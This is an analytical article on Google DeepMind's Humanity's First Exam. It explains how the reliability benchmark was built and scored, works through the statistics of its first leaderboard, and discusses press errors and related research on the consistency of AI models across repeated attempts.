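# Humanity's First Exam: the first leaderboard and the gap between what AI models can do and what they do every time

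## How the exam was built and how it is scored

Humanity's First Exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to compare AI models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 24 November 2026 on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science contests and public leaderboards. Its 544 questions concern short texts and everyday pictures, and require common sense, careful looking or a little arithmetic. The questions come in 136 groups of four. The scoring makes the exam hard, because a model earns full credit for a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on every try.

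In *Humanity's First Exam*, the technical report released with the test, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) start with an oddity that many users have noticed. Models now win programming contests and contribute to computer-checked proofs in mathematics, yet they occasionally miscount a handful of objects. Researchers call this the "jagged frontier" because what models can and cannot do doesn't match what people find easy and hard. Kelly and colleagues partly blame testing. Most benchmarks use increasingly specialised questions and record whether a model gets the answer in one attempt, or in the best of several, which measures the upper limit of its ability. A developer who wants to let a model work unattended also needs to know how often it fails at things it should never fail at.

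Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean only that a model consistently produces correct answers, not that the provider's servers stay up. They restricted the exam to single questions with single answers so that every error would be the model's own. They excluded agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, because agents can fail because of the tools.

The name plays on that of a much harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions written by specialists around the world, covering dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. Models had by then passed 90 percent on popular general tests, and the organisers intended theirs to be the final academic benchmark with fixed answers. They rejected questions that existing models could answer. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI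 and a consortium of contributors published the journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), in *Nature* in January 2026. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists the original set among the legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, but keeps a set called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

Both exams select for questions that models tend to get wrong. Only a few specialists can answer the questions on one exam, while nearly anyone can answer those on the other.

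### From social-media complaints to 321 seed prompts

Kelly and colleagues first collected widely shared posts from X and Reddit that showed newly released models failing at elementary tasks. The posts covered five broad areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with false premises. The team excluded image-generation failures because it wanted text answers that a marker can grade objectively.

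The team then assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of model failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. Each prompt was one question put to a model, either as text or as text with an image. The pilot showed that the five areas were too coarse. A single prompt often mixed several skills, so the team could not tell from a wrong answer which skill had failed. If asked for the total price of the red items on a shelf, for example, a model could go wrong on the colours, the price tags or the sum. The team therefore labelled the pilot prompts by finer skills and grouped the labels into 23 categories, each meant to isolate one ability. "Algorithmic and Symbolic Execution", for instance, covers manipulating symbols strictly by rule, regardless of their meaning. "Constraint Satisfaction" covers instructions that force a model to suppress what it would naturally write.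 "Commonsense and Physical Reasoning" covers gravity and the fact that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

For the exam itself the team wrote new prompts. This was a sensible precaution, since a question that has gone around Reddit may well have entered the training data of later models together with its answer. Kelly and colleagues call these new questions seed prompts, because each was to grow into a group of four. A candidate had to meet three requirements:

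1. It had to target a single one of the 23 abilities.
2. At least one model on a panel of five had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.
3. Reviewers had to approve it on each of three yes-or-no tags, named Simplicity, Relatability and Shock Value.

The calibration panel consisted of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. The team ran it in May and June 2026, so the newer models that led the leaderboard in November were not used to choose the questions.

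Each model gets four tries at the same question because its answer can differ from one run to the next. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and the software normally picks each piece at random from those the model gives a high probability. Researchers call each sampled answer a rollout. Four rollouts from each of five models make twenty answers, and one wrong answer was enough for a candidate question to pass.

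That requirement is easy to meet. If every panel model answered a question correctly 95 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error in twenty independent answers would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, so the question would probably have been included. At 99 percent accuracy, the chance is still 18 percent. The rule therefore admitted plenty of questions that the panel nearly always got right and mostly excluded those it never missed. As a result, the exam samples easy questions that at least one model has got wrong, rather than easy questions in general, which affects how its scores can be interpreted.

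The three tags reflect the project's origin in viral posts, and Kelly and colleagues call them "virality criteria". A prompt has Simplicity if both the task and the way a model fails at it are easy to explain. It has Relatability if people can easily solve it by common sense or perception, without expertise. It has Shock Value if a leading model's wrong answer looks absurd beside everything else the model can do. A dull question that models get wrong in a dull way would not qualify, even if it were useful to a business.

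One published example shows a scene with coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam coming off them. The answer is 4. Another shows a neon sign with several words on it and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. The answer is green; yellow; white; blue; blue. The mug question belongs to the object counting category and the sign question to colour identification, and several models from different companies fail them. The sign question also takes a little letter-counting, so "a single ability" is perhaps best understood as the ability that the question mainly tests.

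By the end of this stage the team had 321 seed prompts, spread over all 23 categories.

### From 321 seeds to 136 families

Only 136 of the 321 seeds reached the exam. Each forms a family with three close variants. Three categories lost all their seeds, so the finished exam covers 20 abilities instead of 23. Analogical reasoning (A is to B as C is to D), for example, is still in the list of categories but has zero families.

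*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four independent human raters correctly answered each of the 136 surviving seeds, and that the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. Four raters answering 136 seeds would give 544 answers. If the average covers exactly these answers, 494 were right and 50 were wrong. Since no seed could have more than one wrong answer, all four raters must have been right on 86 seeds, and one must have been wrong on each of the other 50. Most people get these easy questions right but still make some mistakes, and how fairly their average can be compared with the models' scores is open to dispute.

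The variants change the wording, objects or layout of the seed but keep its underlying logic. They are meant to catch a model that solves one version of a task but fails another. A few earlier benchmarks tested whether a model repeats its successes from one run to the next, and a few others tested whether it still succeeds when the question changes. Kelly and colleagues consider the exam new because they know of no earlier benchmark that tested both for elementary tasks in text and images.

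The exam has 316 prompts with images, in 79 families, and 228 with text alone, in 57 families, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Prompts with images make up 58 percent of the exam. Among the abilities tested, constraint satisfaction has 13 families, algorithmic and symbolic execution 8, commonsense and physical reasoning 4, general arithmetic 3, and reasoning about causes and hypotheticals 2. The main score is an average over families, so each family is worth about 0.7 of a percentage point, and constraint satisfaction counts for more than six times as much as reasoning about causes and hypotheticals.

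### What is public, and the contest for new questions

Google DeepMind has published 112 of the 544 prompts, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with attribution, and keeps the other 432 private. If the whole exam were online, its questions and answers would eventually end up in training data, and a model could score well by having seen the answers. Keeping most of the prompts private makes this much harder, but it also means that outsiders can check only about a fifth of the exam for ambiguous questions or mistaken answers. Kelly and colleagues chose the public prompts as a stratified sample, drawing from each of the exam's subdivisions separately so that the sample would resemble the whole. The official score covers all 544 prompts.

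A test made of other models' past mistakes soon goes out of date, so Google DeepMind has added a contest to the leaderboard in which anyone may submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The contest runs for three weeks, until 15 December 2026. The prizes are worth $50,000 and, according to Rojas, consist of Kaggle merchandise, not cash. The organisers expect the winning questions to help shape later versions of the exam.

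### Three ways to count success

All the scores are calculated from the same set of answers, each marked right or wrong, but they differ in how many answers each one combines.

The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of single answers that are correct. This is ordinary accuracy, and the name distinguishes it from the related measures.

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is correct. It comes from tests in which models write computer programs. A programmer can run a program against a set of checks and throw away the ones that fail, so a model that produces one working program in ten attempts is of real use. Kulal and colleagues used the measure in 2019, and researchers at OpenAI made it standard in 2021 with HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems.

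pass^k is the chance that all k tries are correct. Kelly and colleagues take it from work that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. Those researchers had built τ-bench, a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. Here nobody can throw away the failures. If an agent cancels the wrong flight, it is no comfort to the passenger that it would have cancelled the right one on another day.

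Pass@k and pass^k are equal when k is 1, and the gap between them widens as k grows. For example, if a model answers a prompt correctly 90 percent of the time and each try is independent, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.1^4, or 99.99 percent, while its pass^4 is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent.

The exam's main score, family pass^4, extends the stricter count from one prompt to four. A model succeeds on a family if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The matching ceiling score, family pass@4, requires only success within four tries. Kelly and colleagues subtract family pass^4 from family pass@4 to get the Family Reliability Gap, measured in percentage points.

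### Six answers, four tries

Faisal reports that the researchers gave each model 544 prompts six times each, for a total of 3,264 answers per model. The models had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer usually places ahead of a user's question), no web search and no means to run code.

Since the score concerns four tries, one needs a way to get from six to four. Using the first four answers and ignoring the rest would waste a third of the data. The standard method considers every possible choice of four answers from the six and finds the share of these choices in which all four are correct. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four answers from six. If c of the six answers are correct, C(c, 4) of those choices contain correct answers only. The estimate of pass^4 for the prompt is therefore

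C(c, 4) / C(6, 4).

The corresponding estimate of pass@4 is 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4), because four chosen answers include no correct one only if all four come from the 6 − c wrong answers.

| Correct answers out of six | pass@1 | Estimated pass^4 | Estimated pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 66.7% | 1/15 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 0 | 14/15 |
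| 1 | 16.7% | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Counting the choices of four answers out of six gives an unbiased estimate, because any four of the answers are a fair sample of four tries, and averaging over fair samples adds no bias. Raising the observed accuracy to the fourth power gives an estimate that is too high on average, because a lucky sample raises the result more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. For five correct answers out of six, counting gives 0.33, while the fourth power gives 0.48.

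The same method applies to a family of four prompts. For each prompt, it gives the share of four-answer combinations in which every answer is correct. Multiplying the four shares gives the share of combinations in which all sixteen answers are correct.

For example, a model that gives 6, 6, 6 and 5 correct answers out of six in a family has answered 23 times out of 24 correctly, so its pass@1 on the family is 95.8 percent. The one wrong answer lowers its estimated family pass^4 from 1 to one third (1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3). The last factor is 1/3 because a random draw of four of those six answers includes the wrong one two times out of three.

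A second error in the same family lowers the estimate much less than the first, because there is little credit left to lose. The estimate drops from 1/3 to 1/15 if the error is on the same prompt, or to 1/9 if it is on another prompt. After that, the family earns almost no credit, so further errors in it hardly matter.

The score depends on where the errors are as well as how many there are. Suppose two models each give 24 wrong answers out of 3,264, so both have a pass@1 of 99.3 percent. The first makes one error in each of 24 families, loses two thirds of the credit for each, and ends with a family pass^4 of 88.2 percent. The second makes all 24 errors in one family, which it fails completely, and ends with 99.3 percent. A model with scattered errors can therefore rank below a model that makes more errors in fewer families.

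The published scores are consistent with partial credit but not with a plain count of perfect families. The top score, 92.4 percent, would equal 125.7 of the 136 families, while 125 perfect families would give 91.9 percent and 126 would give 92.6 percent. The lowest score, 18.6 percent, doesn't correspond to a whole number of families either.

Kelly and colleagues also give each score a margin of error. According to Rojas, they calculate it with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing new exams. A computer picks 136 families at random from the existing 136, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this 10,000 times. The spread of the results indicates how much the score depends on which families happened to be in the exam. The computer picks whole families rather than single prompts because the four prompts in a family are similar, and a model that fails one is more likely to fail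 the others. Treating the 544 prompts as independent would make the margins of error too small.

### What counts as solving a family once

The meaning of the ceiling score is clear for a single prompt but ambiguous for a family of four. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes it as getting a question right once across repeated tries, while Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once. Solving a family "at least once" could mean that a model has to get each of the four prompts right at least once in four tries, or that one correct answer to any of them is enough.

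The published numbers are compatible with both readings. The five leading models all score 100 percent on family pass@4. If the demanding reading is correct and the researchers used the standard estimate, these models failed practically no prompt more than three times out of six, as the table above shows. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a pass@1 of 97.8 percent, or about 72 wrong answers, and its family pass^4 is equivalent to losing about ten families. Since a family with any error loses between two thirds and all of its credit, those 72 errors must fall in 11 to 15 families. Those families contain 44 to 60 prompts, easily enough to hold 72 errors with no more than three on any prompt. For example, two wrong answers on nearly every prompt of nine families, plus one wrong answer in each of two more families, would give 72 errors and a family pass^4 of 92.4 percent. On the lenient reading,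 the errors could also be concentrated in fewer prompts, because a model can fail one prompt all six times and still reach 100 percent if it gets another prompt in the same family right. The lowest floor, 18.6 percent, is also compatible with both readings. A model that answered every prompt correctly 90 percent of the time would have a family pass^4 of about 18.5 percent and a family pass@4 above 99 percent on either reading.

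The meaning of the Family Reliability Gap depends on which reading is used. On the demanding reading, a model with a perfect ceiling has shown that it can do every task in the exam, so any loss on the strict score comes from inconsistency. On the lenient reading, the gap can also include prompts that the model never answers correctly. "Can solve but does not always solve" would be the wrong description for those prompts, and each prompt's separate pass@4 would be a better guide to what the model can do.

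## The first leaderboard, model by model

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads the first leaderboard with 92.4 percent on family pass^4, the main score, which requires sixteen correct answers for each family of four prompts. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, is second, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Neon, is third. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the weakest scored 18.6 percent.

The 18 models are a mix of frontier models, which are a company's most capable, and fast-tier models, which are smaller, faster and cheaper. Faisal names five of them and gives the lowest score without naming the model that received it. The table combines Faisal's figures with those in the paper's abstract, and a dash marks a figure missing from both.

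| Place | Model | Company | pass@1 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 7.6 |
| 2 | GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 97.3% | 100% | – | – |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 96.8% | 100% | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | 100% | – | – |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | – | 100% | 80.5% | 19.5 |
| 6 or lower | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | – | – | 73.7% | – |
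| 18 | – | – | – | 98.7% | 18.6% | 80.1 |

Carbon must be fifth, because its score of 80.5 percent is the lowest among the top five. All five leaders reached 100 percent on family pass@4, which counts success within four tries, so Carbon's gap is 19.5 points. The largest gap on the leaderboard, 80.1 points, is only possible for a model with a family pass^4 below 20 percent, so it almost certainly belongs to the last-place model. Adding the gap to that model's 18.6 percent gives the 98.7 percent family pass@4 in the table.

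The last-place model, which scored 18.6 percent, comes from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Kelly and colleagues chart twelve representative models, four from each company, and the lowest score in the chart is also 18.6 percent.

The press reports don't name the fourth-placed model either, but the top five's average limits what the missing scores could be. Kelly and colleagues give that average as 85.8 percent for family pass^4, so the five scores add up to about 429. Subtracting Astra's 92.4 and Carbon's 80.5 leaves about 256.1 for the three models in between, an average of 85.4. Since the models are in descending order, Sol must have at least 85.4 percent and the fourth-placed model at most 85.4. Neon's score must be between about 81.9 percent (if Sol ties with Astra and Neon ties with the fourth-placed model) and about 87.8 percent (if Neon ties with Sol and the fourth-placed model ties with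 Carbon).

Rojas writes that Sol followed "close behind" Astra. That is true of single answers, where Sol trailed by half a percentage point, or about 16 answers out of 3,264. On the main score, Sol's gap to Astra could be anywhere from zero to seven points.

The top five models are 11.9 points apart on the main score, family pass^4, but only about two points apart on pass@1, the share of single answers that are correct, and they all tie on family pass@4. Family pass@4 is of little use for ranking even further down, since Rojas reports that the top twelve models all scored between 99.3 and 100 percent on it, a difference of one family. The paper gives a range of 98.5 to 100 percent for the twelve models in its chart, but those include the weakest model and so are not the top twelve.

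### Where the order is unexpected

Faisal describes Carbon as Google's flagship, but Neon, from the same Gemini 4 generation, finished two places above it. Their main scores differ by somewhere between 1.4 and 7.3 points.

Claude Fable 5.2's result is more surprising, because the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first, at its highest setting, in November 2026. On Humanity's First Exam, it trails Astra by 18.7 points and isn't in the top five. The two results are compatible because the exam involves no programming, research or specialist knowledge, and the models had no tools. A model can be the best at long, difficult work and still get simple tasks, such as counting mugs, wrong more often than a rival.

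The reasoning settings may also have affected the order. Many current models can use more or less computation to think before they answer, and whoever runs the test chooses how much. Rojas notes that each published score is for a model at a specific setting, and that rankings can shift when companies change those settings. Neither Rojas nor Faisal says which setting each model used, so Neon may have beaten Carbon because it is more reliable or only because it used more computation.

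Settings probably can't explain all of the differences, though. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Text-only families make up 42 percent of the main score, so a setting that allows more reasoning would mostly affect less than half of the exam.

### How firm the order is

A score based on 136 families is fairly imprecise. If each family simply counted as passed or failed, the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary between exams of this size, would be

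√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.924 × 0.076/136) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points for Astra. The 95 percent range extends about two standard errors each way, so it is 92.4 plus or minus 4.5, or roughly 88 to 97 percent. The same calculation gives 74 to 87 percent for Carbon and 66 to 81 percent for Fable 5.2.

Kelly and colleagues use a bootstrap for their 95 percent intervals, which should be slightly narrower than the simple formula's. The formula assumes that every family scores either 0 or 1, which gives the largest possible spread for a given average. In practice some families get partial credit, which reduces the spread. The effect is small for Astra, because it must score close to 0 on most of the families where it makes errors. In the earlier example, where its 72 errors fall in eleven families, the margin is 4.3 points instead of the formula's 4.5.

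The bootstrap range is also likely to be lopsided, because Astra's score is close to the maximum and can fall further than it can rise. On an exam of this size, a model at Astra's level would miss between 5 and 17 families about 95 percent of the time, scoring between 87.5 and 96.3 percent.

Astra's lead over Carbon, Google's flagship, is fairly secure because their ranges don't overlap. Its lead over Neon is harder to judge. Neon scored at most about 87.8 percent, at least 4.6 points behind Astra, but their ranges may well overlap. Overlapping ranges don't necessarily mean that the models can't be told apart.

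The separate ranges mostly show how much each score depends on which families are in the exam. Both models were tested on the same families, so if the exam had more families that are hard for every model, both scores would fall and the difference between them would change much less. Comparing two models therefore means looking at the families where their results differ.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Astra fails 10 families outright and Neon fails the same 10 plus 7 others, which would give them 92.6 and 87.5 percent. Only those 7 families help show which model is better, and Astra does better on all of them. If the models were equally reliable, each of the 7 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all 7 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^7, or 1.6 percent, so Astra's lead would be hard to put down to luck.

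But if the two models shared no failures, they would differ on 27 families, 17 favouring Astra and 10 favouring Neon. Two equally reliable models would split at least that unevenly about 25 percent of the time, so the lead would be weak evidence that Astra is more reliable. The scores and each model's range are the same in both examples, and only the number of shared failures differs.

Models probably share many of their failures. Kelly and colleagues say that models from several companies fail both of their published example questions, and they chose seed prompts that at least one of five older models had failed. The exam can therefore separate the leading models better than their individual ranges suggest, though how much better depends on the pair. A bootstrap can measure this directly by scoring both models on each redrawn exam and recording the difference.

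Carbon's 6.8-point lead over Fable 5.2 is less secure than its size suggests. It amounts to about nine families. If we again count each family as either passed or failed, Carbon fails about 27 and Fable about 36. The coin-toss test would separate them at the usual 5 percent level only if Carbon failed no more than four families that Fable passed. That would require at least 23 shared failures, which is possible for models from different companies but is a lot to assume.

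Small differences deserve even less weight. A single wrong answer can lower a model's main score by 0.49 of a point, so one answer out of 3,264 may decide the order of two models half a point apart. The 18 models also form 153 pairs, so anyone who compares every pair will find a few apparently clear differences by chance.

None of these calculations accounts for how the questions were chosen. The bootstrap resamples the question families that Google DeepMind wrote and kept, so the intervals apply to similar questions. They don't show what the results would be if another team chose the easy questions by different rules.

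### A Google exam with OpenAI in front

Google's researchers wrote the questions, ran the models and published a table in which their company's flagship is fifth, 11.9 points behind a rival. This is good evidence that Google didn't build the exam to advertise its own models, since it could have changed the questions or left the results unpublished.

A rival's first place doesn't prove that the exam treats every company equally, because a rival that is far enough ahead can come first even on an exam that favours its maker. An exam can also disadvantage its maker by accident, for instance through the choice of older models used to select the questions. Google still has at least two models in the top five, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is further down.

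Future results will be harder to interpret than this one. Google DeepMind holds all 544 prompts, while developers at other companies can openly study only the 112 public ones. If a Google model comes first next year, sceptics will ask whether it was trained on any of the 432 private prompts or on questions modelled on them. Nothing suggests that Google intends to do this, and it would defeat the purpose of keeping the prompts private. Still, a rival's lead on Google's exam is more convincing than a Google lead would be. Both would be easier to trust if an outside organisation held the private prompts.

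### Changes since the launch

The leaderboard on Kaggle is live, so its order can change after the technical report, but no change in the top three had been reported by early December. On 28 November, four days after the launch, Faisal found the models in the same order as in the report, with Astra first. Rojas listed the same top three on 4 December and counted roughly eighteen models. Rojas's article presents the scores as launch results and doesn't say when Rojas last checked the live page, so it is weaker evidence than Faisal's that the order hadn't changed.

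Companies could change the order by releasing new models or running existing ones with more reasoning. Later versions of the exam may also contain new questions from the public contest. Scores from different versions won't be directly comparable, because a model's score could drop several points if the new questions are harder for it.

### Errors in the press coverage

Rojas writes that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong on repeated tries. The figure comes from the 7.6 percent that Astra lost on the main score, but that score counts families of four questions, and a family can fail because of a single question. The share of questions that Astra misses at least once in four tries is therefore at most 7.6 percent, and would be that high only if Astra missed all four questions in every failed family. It is at least 2.2 percent, the rate at which Astra gets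 a single answer wrong. The correct figure for questions is between one in 45 and one in 13, and Rojas reports the worst case as if it were the result.

Faisal counts families correctly but says that the best model fails nearly one in twelve, when 7.6 percent is closer to one in thirteen. About 2 in 100 of the model's answers are wrong, but the article's introduction says that it fails "nearly 8% of the time", which a reader would naturally take to mean about 8 in 100 answers.

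Sources give two figures for the top five's average. The paper and Faisal give 85.8 percent, but Rojas gave 85.6 in an article on 27 November. The next day, the Swedish site Techkoll repeated the lower figure in *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), which it labels as written by AI and reviewed by a person. Techkoll lists the technical report among its sources but attributes the figure to GCN, the website that published Rojas's article. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but the paper's figure is the one to use.

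Astra answers correctly sixteen times in a row on more than nine in ten of the exam's 136 families, but not on all of them. Techkoll's headline, that none of the 18 models answered correctly every time, is accurate for the exam as a whole. But the article also cites the news site The Decoder for the claim that even Astra can't answer correctly sixteen times in a row, which is wrong for most families.

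Rojas also misread the notation for the main score, describing it as "family pass to the fourth power", when the 4 is the number of tries. The mistake is easy to miss with Astra, because 97.8 percent to the fourth power is 91.5 percent, close to its real score of 92.4. It is clearer with Carbon, which scored 80.5 percent. Its pass@1 rounds to at least 96 percent, and the fourth power of that would be at least 83 percent.

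Google DeepMind released the exam and its results together, ten days before the article of 4 December. The article wrongly says that the results came months after the exam's launch and that Google "lost its lead", although this was the first leaderboard and Google had no earlier lead to lose.

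## The view that single-answer scores hide a real weakness

Kelly and colleagues argue that the leaderboard shows a weakness that ordinary tests miss. They distinguish what a model can do at its best (its capability ceiling) from what it does every time (its reliability floor). The five leading models reach 100 percent on family pass@4, which measures the ceiling, but average 85.8 percent on family pass^4, which measures the floor.

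The argument starts from the premise that a benchmark can rank models only while their scores differ, so its makers write a harder set of questions once most models pass. People therefore stop testing models on the easy questions just when models get most of them right, and nobody checks whether models ever get them all right.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that at least some of the errors recorded on easy benchmarks were the models' own. When a model scores 95 percent on such a benchmark, researchers tend to blame the other 5 percent on mistakes in the answer key and move on. Vendrow and colleagues went through examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and removed wrong labels and ambiguous questions. A reliable model should score 100 percent on the resulting "platinum benchmarks", but the best models of early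 2025, now long out of date, still failed some elementary maths word problems.

Accuracy on single answers counts every failure but doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions each time. Suppose two models each average 80 percent on ten questions. The steady model always gets the same eight right and the same two wrong, while the erratic model has an 80 percent chance on every question. Over four tries, the steady model gets eight questions right every time, but the erratic model does so on only about four, since 0.8^4 is 0.41. Counting the best of four tries hides this weakness further, because the erratic model then scores 99.8 percent and looks much better than the steady one, which still scores 80. Someone using the steady model can learn which questions not to give it, but the erratic model is equally likely to fail on any of them.

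Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail elementary tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. The ceiling scores suggest inconsistency, but only if family pass@4 is read strictly, as requiring at least one correct answer to each of the four prompts.

Kelly and colleagues describe two forms of inconsistency. A model may succeed on many attempts at a task but not all of them, or it may solve one task every time but fail a closely related one. Either way, users can't easily tell where a model is worth using. They argue that when work is automated or urgent, or when mistakes are serious, people will hand over a task only if they are confident that the model will succeed.

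### Jagged ability and the headline results

The idea that AI ability is uneven predates the exam by a few years. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, in an experiment with management consultants. Consultants who used GPT-4 did better on a range of business tasks but worse on one that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model's ability, though it looked no harder than the others. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used "jagged intelligence" to describe models that could solve difficult maths problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Rojas reports that Kaggle used Karpathy's phrase when it announced the exam.

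Kelly and colleagues cite three recent achievements as high points of the edge. The first is a gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest. The second is OpenAI's computer-checked progress in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The third, also from 2026, is a Lean 4 formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. Lean 4 is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

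The contrast with miscounted coffee mugs is weaker than it looks. Kelly and colleagues write that "these same models" fail at simple tasks, but they credit the achievements to companies and individual researchers without naming the models involved. Those models may not be on the leaderboard at all. Laboratories also do such work with models they haven't released, and the programming medal is older than any of the leaderboard's top models. In addition, a model has to find a proof only once. The exam allows a fairer comparison within a single model. GPT-6.2 Astra solves every family within four tries but loses 7.6 points when every try must succeed.

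However, that comparison doesn't quite fit the idea of a jagged frontier, which Kelly and colleagues describe as a boundary that includes some very complex tasks but excludes some trivial ones. If the leading models can do every task on the exam, the trivial tasks are inside the boundary, but the models sometimes fail well inside it. Dell'Acqua's consultants needed to know which tasks to keep from the model, so a clearer picture of the boundary would have helped them. It would be less help to someone whose model gets the same question right five times out of six.

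### Earlier tests that repeat a task

The case for a hidden weakness also draws on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which introduced pass^k to test whether a customer-service agent could be trusted to do the same job repeatedly. In each task, a second language model plays a customer who might want to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. The agent looks up the order, follows the company's written policy and changes the records. It succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its messages give the customer the information requested. The benchmark had 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline.

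The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61 percent of single attempts at the shop tasks and 35 percent at the airline tasks. Its chance of succeeding at a shop task eight times in a row was under 25 percent. GPT-4o is now several generations old, but its results still show how to read this kind of drop. If the agent had had the same 61 percent chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2 percent of the time (0.612^8). The actual rate was far higher, so the agent must have succeeded almost every time on a fair number of tasks and been inconsistent or failed almost every time on others.

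The repeated tries in τ-bench also varied in their input. Yao and colleagues set the agent's randomness to zero, so that it always picked the most likely next piece of text, but let the simulated customer's wording vary. Much of the variation between runs therefore probably came from the customer phrasing the same request differently. Yao and colleagues saw this as a strength, because real customers also vary their wording. However, we can't tell from a low pass^8 whether the agent was inconsistent with identical input or sensitive to wording.

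*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telephone-support tasks in which the customer also has to act, for instance by switching off airplane mode when the agent asks. The researchers ran each task four times, with randomness set to zero for both the agent and the simulated customer. On single attempts, GPT-4.1 succeeded at 74 percent of shop tasks, 56 percent of airline tasks and 34 percent of telephone-support tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on single attempts at airline and telephone tasks, with 49 percent on the latter, but its telephone score fell faster as the number of required successes rose. Anyone who saw only the single-attempt scores would have thought the model equally dependable at both jobs.

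Some of the unreliability these tests measure, though, comes from the simulated customers rather than the agents. When Barres and colleagues had people check the conversations, they found customer errors serious enough to prevent success in 13 percent of the airline conversations and 6 percent of the telephone ones. At that rate, even a flawless airline agent would succeed only 87 percent of the time. If the errors were independent across runs, it would succeed four times in a row on only 57 percent of tasks (0.87^4). Humanity's First Exam avoids this problem by asking one question and taking one answer.

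Repeated runs have become more common in 2026 but are still not standard. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that SWE-bench, a widely used test of fixing bugs in real software, scores one attempt per bug, and that tests of web browsing also score one attempt per task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) finds the same practice in tests of agents that operate a computer.

When researchers do repeat the tasks, the order of the models can change. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents published in November, gives each agent five runs at every task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6 percent of its runs and GPT-6 Astra, a forerunner of the exam's leader, on 23.4 percent, so a conventional ranking by full credit would put Claude ahead. Claude also earned full credit at least once on more tasks, 47 to 36. But Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15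 tasks, compared with only 9 for Claude. These results favor Claude for users who can check several attempts and keep the best, but give users who get a single attempt and can't check it a reason to prefer Astra.

The same test gives perhaps the clearest example of an average hiding inconsistency. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score of any model, varying by about 0.4 points between runs of the benchmark. But it was the least consistent model on individual tasks, where its results typically varied by 16.9 points between runs. Good luck on some tasks cancelled out bad luck on others, so a tester who compared only the totals from repeated runs would have concluded that Fable 5.1 was the most stable model.

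*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, twenty times each. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9 percent of the tasks, the highest figure of any model, but its pass^20, the estimated chance of succeeding on all twenty attempts, was 17.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3 percent, but second on pass^20, with 46.9 percent. The pass^20 figures are, if anything, too high, because they come from a "plug-in" estimate that raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with nineteen successes out of twenty still earns some credit. GPT-5.2, for example, gets 11.8 percent on this estimate, although it succeeded all twenty times on 44 tasks, or 8.7 percent.

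It is less clear whether this weakness is going away as models improve. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, at diagnosing the causes of faults, with three runs per case. Switching to Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points, but it cut the share solved on some runs and not others from 32–36 percent to 7–8 percent. Sol could solve few cases that Luna never solved, but it was far more consistent. A best-of-three score (pass@3) would have shown almost none of that improvement, while single-run accuracy (pass@1) would have shown much of it, so this result is stronger evidence against pass@k than against pass@1.

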